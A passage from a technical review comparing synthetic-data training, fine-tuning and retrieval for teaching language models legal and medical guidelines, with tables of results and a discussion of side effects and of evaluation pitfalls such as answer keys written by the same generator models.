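| Reinforcement learning only | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Continued pre-training, one generator | 69.6% | 66.3% |
| Continued pre-training, four generators | 71.1% | 86.3% |
| The same, then supervised fine-tuning | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 85.4% |

Nearly all of the gain on open questions came from continued pre-training. On the true-or-false statements, reinforcement learning added as much as pre-training, probably because it taught the model to compare a statement with what it had read. But GPT-5.2 wrote both the training statements and the test statements, so the model may also have learned which details GPT-5.2 tends to change. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score by 4.8 points without teaching the model anything about the held-out guidelines, so at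 least some of the benefit came from practice with the format.

The next table separates the effects of format and number of generators on the open questions.

| Formats in the corpus | One generator | Four generators |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 52.4% | 73.0% |
| Articles | 60.9% | 76.9% |
| Paraphrases and articles | 65.4% | 83.8% |
| Paraphrases, articles and question-answer pairs | 66.3% | 86.3% |

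Four generators also produced four times as many documents as one, so the 20-point difference in the last row combines the effects of more variety and more text. The team could have separated these effects by comparing 40 outputs from one model with ten from each of four.

The same problem affects the comparison of formats. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared corpora of equal size and found that mixing three kinds of rewritten document was barely better than using the best kind alone. But mixing documents with question-answer pairs beat using either documents or pairs alone. In the Brazilian study, adding question-answer pairs raised the score by only 2.5 points with four generators. That is 11 of the 445 questions, and the gain could be chance. Those pairs covered the half of the guidelines that was not held out, so they could teach the model how to answer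 but not what the held-out guidelines recommend.

### Simple and graded questions in the German study

Bashir and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the questions from their single prompt and, separately, on those from their four graded prompts. They tested the models on sections of the Civil Code kept out of training, and on court decisions and other legal documents from the web, which they supplied with the question. GPT-4.1 graded the open answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

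| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: untrained / simple / graded | Gemma 3 12B: untrained / simple / graded |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, open | 39.2 / 37.6 / 59.2 | 36.8 / 46.6 / 76.4 |
| Web documents, open | 43.0 / 35.4 / 55.4 | 38.7 / 41.8 / 54.5 |
| Civil Code, multiple choice | 64.0 / 64.2 / 68.2 | 67.0 / 67.1 / 75.1 |
| Web documents, multiple choice | 60.9 / 59.9 / 66.1 | 66.8 / 66.9 / 71.2 |

Training on the simple data lowered Llama's score on open questions about web documents by 7.6 points, or about 56 of 732 questions, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. One likely reason is that the simple prompt can produce answers as short as "BGB § 857", which are poor practice for explaining what a long document means.

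The graded data helped in every case, but its questions were more varied than those in the simple data, and a reviewer model had removed a quarter of them. The team left the simple data unreviewed to keep it a minimal baseline, so the results don't show how much the review contributed. Reviewing the simple data and training on it again would help to answer this. The simple prompt may also have been weak. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that carefully tuning simple prompts can eliminate the advantage of multi-stage prompting over simpler methods.

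Unlike the Brazilian model, the German models had never trained on the sections in the Civil Code test, so Gemma's 39.6-point gain on the open questions can't come from learning those sections. It more likely learned to give the kind of answer that GPT-4.1 accepts, or to make better use of law it had already learned. Its gain was only 8.1 points on multiple-choice questions about the same code, where the style of the answer matters less. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) notes that after supervised fine-tuning, it is hard to tell new knowledge from adaptation to an answer format.

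### Removing the guidelines from MeditronFO

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested the value of their guideline questions, which made up 24% of the corpus, by training without them. The table shows how each change affected the average score on four multiple-choice medical tests, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Change | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the guideline questions | +0.54 (−0.53 to +1.66) | −0.73 (−1.75 to +0.26) |
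| Remove the existing public questions | −2.19 (−3.26 to −1.08) | −3.39 (−4.40 to −2.41) |
| Train again on the full corpus | Not tested | −0.65 (−1.58 to +0.26) |

Removing the guideline questions changed the larger model's score by about as much as repeating the training run did. It also made no clear difference on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions with marking criteria written by doctors. The existing public questions mattered more, which makes sense because several of them come from the same collections as the tests.

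The guideline questions may still have taught the model something. The tests cover general medicine, so a model could learn hundreds of specific recommendations from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence without scoring any higher. Harm from incorrect examples could also have cancelled out the benefit of correct ones, since the reviewer models flagged factual errors in about one in seven of the guideline questions they sampled. A test on the guidelines themselves, such as the Brazilian one, would show more clearly what the model learned.

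### Training a model to use what a search finds

*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes small models fine-tuned to answer from search results of uneven quality. The prompt contained the passage with the answer and three distracting passages for 70% of the training questions, and only distracting passages for the rest. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training responses, with instructions to say when the passages didn't settle the question. Each training set had only 150 to 200 examples.

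The table gives scores on RePASs, ObliQA's measure of support, contradiction and obligation coverage. All the models had access to search results. The team trained them on the Abu Dhabi rules and then tested them on Australian case law.

| Model | Abu Dhabi rules: before / after training | Australian cases: before / after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.668 / 0.725 | 0.642 / 0.581 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.673 / 0.713 | 0.559 / 0.586 |
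| Gemma-2-2B | 0.594 / 0.666 | 0.477 / 0.453 |

All three models improved on the rules they had trained on, but two got worse on the Australian cases. Gemma covered only 1.3% of the obligations in those cases. The team's explanation is that it had learned to write short, rulebook-style answers. Qwen reached 0.725 on the Abu Dhabi rules without any training when the prompt included three worked examples, so a developer should try that before training.

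The scores are weak evidence of accuracy. Qwen without fine-tuning scored 0.657 when given no passages, only 0.011 less than with them, although its answers misstated obligations and cited nothing. The paper's abstract describes this as a comparison with the "full retrieval pipeline", but the model with passages hadn't been fine-tuned either. The fine-tuned Qwen was ahead by 0.068. Much of that lead came from covering more obligations, which the model could have learned to do from GPT-4o-mini.

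### Side effects

After continued pre-training, the Brazilian model called 58.9% of the statements true, up from 49.9%. Abonizio and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to agree, perhaps because generated documents mostly make positive claims. Exactly half of the statements are true, so the model's overall accuracy and its share of "true" verdicts determine its accuracy on true statements and on false ones. The calculation below assumes that the reported shares of "true" verdicts apply to the held-out statements and the four-generator model.

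| Model | "True" verdicts | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.9% | 59% | 41% |
| Continued pre-training | 58.9% | 80% | 38% |
| Continued pre-training and reinforcement learning | 53.0% | 87% | 19% |

The pre-trained model became much better at recognising true statements but hardly any better at rejecting false ones, so it would still often say "yes" to a doctor who asked it to confirm a wrong dose. Reinforcement learning halved the rate at which the model accepted false statements, probably because half of the statements used in that training were false. Developers who train only on documents should add examples that correct a false statement.

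Training also made several models worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit requests about things like length and format, the Brazilian model fell from 79.7% to 69.3% after pre-training with four generators. MeditronFO's losses were larger, with Apertus-70B dropping from 63.4% to 42.9% and Apertus-8B from 70.1% to 38.6%. OLMo-2-32B rose slightly, so the loss isn't inevitable. The Brazilian model also lost 4.5 points on a set of Brazilian medical residency questions, even though it had just trained on Brazilian guidelines.

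Bashir and colleagues report almost no loss of general ability, but they used multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

The usual remedies did little for the Brazilian model. When the team made general web text half of the training data, the IFEval score stayed at 69.3% and the score on open guideline questions fell from 86.3% to 80.0%. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did worse on both. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues recovered about a third of the IFEval loss for their Apertus models by having Qwen3.8-27B write the answers instead of gpt-oss-120b, so the answering model's style causes part of the loss. *DKL* (2026) proposes training the base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, on the documents and then merging its weights with those of the instruction-following version.

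A trained model may also ignore the text it is given. With keyword search, the untrained Brazilian model classified 90.0% of the true-or-false statements correctly. The model pre-trained with four generators scored 73.9% with the same search, only slightly above its 71.1% without search. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that it partly relied on what it had memorised instead of the retrieved passages. After reinforcement learning, the score with search rose to 95.3%.

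Memorised knowledge may not fully explain the problem. On open questions, the same pre-trained model scored 94.8% with passages from a search by meaning, the study's best result, so it could use retrieved text. It may still have tended to answer "true" when the passage contradicted the statement. Counting its wrong "true" and wrong "false" answers separately would help to settle this. The version trained on one generator's documents scored 89.0% with keyword search, so the problem appeared only with the larger corpus.

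*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a related cause. When a model can already answer many of the training examples from memory, training makes it rely on memory more. The paper's remedy is to train on passages that deliberately contradict what the model has memorized, with answers that follow the passage. For Article 33, a developer could supply a clearly fictional rule with a limit of 40 hours and train the model to answer "40 hours under this rule". The fictional passage has to stay in the prompt, or the model will learn the false limit as a fact.

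### Training compared with supplying the text

The table compares the best results from training a model, from giving an untrained model retrieved text, and from doing both. The last three rows come from Han and colleagues, who evaluated Qwen3 8B on existing tests that their generators had not written.

| Test | Training only | Retrieved text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian guidelines, true or false | 83.9% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
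| Brazilian guidelines, open questions | 86.3% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Fictional stories | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Long patient records | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| Company financial reports | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

Combining training with search gave the highest score on every test, while neither method was consistently better alone. Search quality matters a great deal. On the Brazilian open questions, the untrained model scored 58.2% with keyword search but 86.7% with search by meaning, about the same as the best trained model. A comparison with keyword search alone would have made training look far better. The two Brazilian figures for the combination come from different models. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 94.0% and 93.3% with search by meaning, and is the better choice if only one system is needed.

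Han and colleagues estimate that training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to match retrieval on the stories takes about 142 times as much generated text as source text, and that a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs about 813 times. The Brazilian corpus was only 13 times the length of the shortened guidelines, but its tests came from the same documents and used similar kinds of question. Han and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that accuracy fell when the training text didn't identify its source document, which is another reason to keep the name of the law or guideline in the examples.

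The methods differ more clearly when a rule changes or an answer is wrong.

| Task | Training only | Retrieved text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update a changed rule | Revise the affected examples and train again | Replace the passage | Replace the passage, then test whether the model follows it |
| Trace a wrong answer | Search the training examples for a likely cause | Read the retrieved passage | Read the passage, but the error may come from training |

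The financial regulation study concludes that the main benefit of retrieval is letting a reader trace an answer to a particular provision, which RePASs doesn't measure.

A developer who uses both methods has to check that the answer came from the passage. If the limit in Article 33 changed from 72 to 96 hours, a search could return the new text while the model repeated the old limit from training. The Brazilian results don't rule this out, even after reinforcement learning, because the model had trained on the same guidelines that the search returned. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) shows how to test for this by separately measuring how accurately a model answers from a document and how it responds when someone changes the key evidence. Because regulations are routinely amended, the second measure is at least as important as the first.

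### Why a model can score well by repeating errors

In the Brazilian study, GPT-5.2 wrote the tests from the same guidelines that the generators had rewritten. Any mistake that GPT-5.2 and the generators share counts in the trained model's favour. For example, if both count the 72 hours in Article 33 from the breach itself, the trained model gets the point for repeating the mistake, and a model that has learned the rule correctly loses it.

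Even a few such errors can reverse a comparison between models. On a 100-question test with ten wrong answers in the key, two models might each get 80 of the other 90 questions right. If the first model has learned all ten errors and the second none, the first scores 90% and the second 80%, although the second knows the rules better.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured how much models benefit from taking tests they wrote themselves. Compared with human-written tests, these tests gave seven models an average advantage equal to about 10% of a typical model's score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. The team estimated that wrong answers in the answer key caused 67% of this advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model tends to make the same mistakes when writing the key and taking the test. They attributed the rest to familiar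 topics and wording.

The effect grows when the same model also grades the results. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote translation tests and graded the results, and each ranked itself first on average. The bias was larger than when an independent program graded the translations. These experiments used languages with little training data, where the models' texts are unusually distinctive, so the effect may be smaller for English statutes.

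A trained model can inherit mistakes from the generator that wrote its test, because it learns from that generator's output. The Brazilian team partly avoided this problem, because GPT-5.2 wasn't one of the generators and a different model, GPT-4.1, graded the open answers. However, three of the four generators also came from OpenAI, including GPT-4.1-mini, and models from one company may share errors. The untrained Qwen model, which had learned nothing from these generators, agreed with 90.0% of the true-or-false key when it could read retrieved passages, so the key is probably right in most cases. This check would still miss an error in the extracted text, such as a lost decimal point, that affected every model.

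### What an independent test needs

People who haven't seen the generated examples should write the test questions, preferably from real enquiries. They should write the answers from the official source, not the extracted text, and list the conditions and exceptions each answer must include. For clinical guidelines, a clinician also needs to confirm that the test uses the current edition.

The test also needs source documents that appear nowhere in the training data, even as paraphrases. If the model improves as much on these as on the documents it trained on, it has mainly learned how to answer. A larger gain on the training documents is better evidence that it learned their content. A third group of questions should include an altered passage to check whether the model's answer changes with it.

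HealthBench's doctor-written criteria meet part of this standard, but answer length can still distort the scores. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that Apertus-70B's score rose from 39.4% to 49.3% after training, while its answers grew from about 3,250 to 5,060 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the gain from 9.9 points to 4.6. Answer format can also distort multiple-choice results. EuroLLM-22B seemed to gain 16 points on a general knowledge test, mostly because the marking program could not read 40.7% of the original model's answers but only 2.0% of the trained model's. Developers should therefore report answer length and the share of unreadable answers alongside the scores.

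Human graders, or an expert-checked reviewer model from a different family, should mark the answers without being told which model wrote them. The comparison should include the untrained model with good retrieval, since a developer could use that instead of training.

A more direct way to study faithfulness is to start from the errors an expert audit has found. The developer trains one model on the examples as generated and another on the corrected versions, keeping the number of examples and the training settings the same. The developer should then test both models on the corrected rules and on nearby rules that needed no correction. If the first model repeats the audited errors and the second doesn't, the difference measures the effect of the unfaithful examples. This works only if the audit finds enough errors. With only ten faulty examples, as in the MeditronFO audit, the difference would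 be hard to distinguish from the variation between two training runs.
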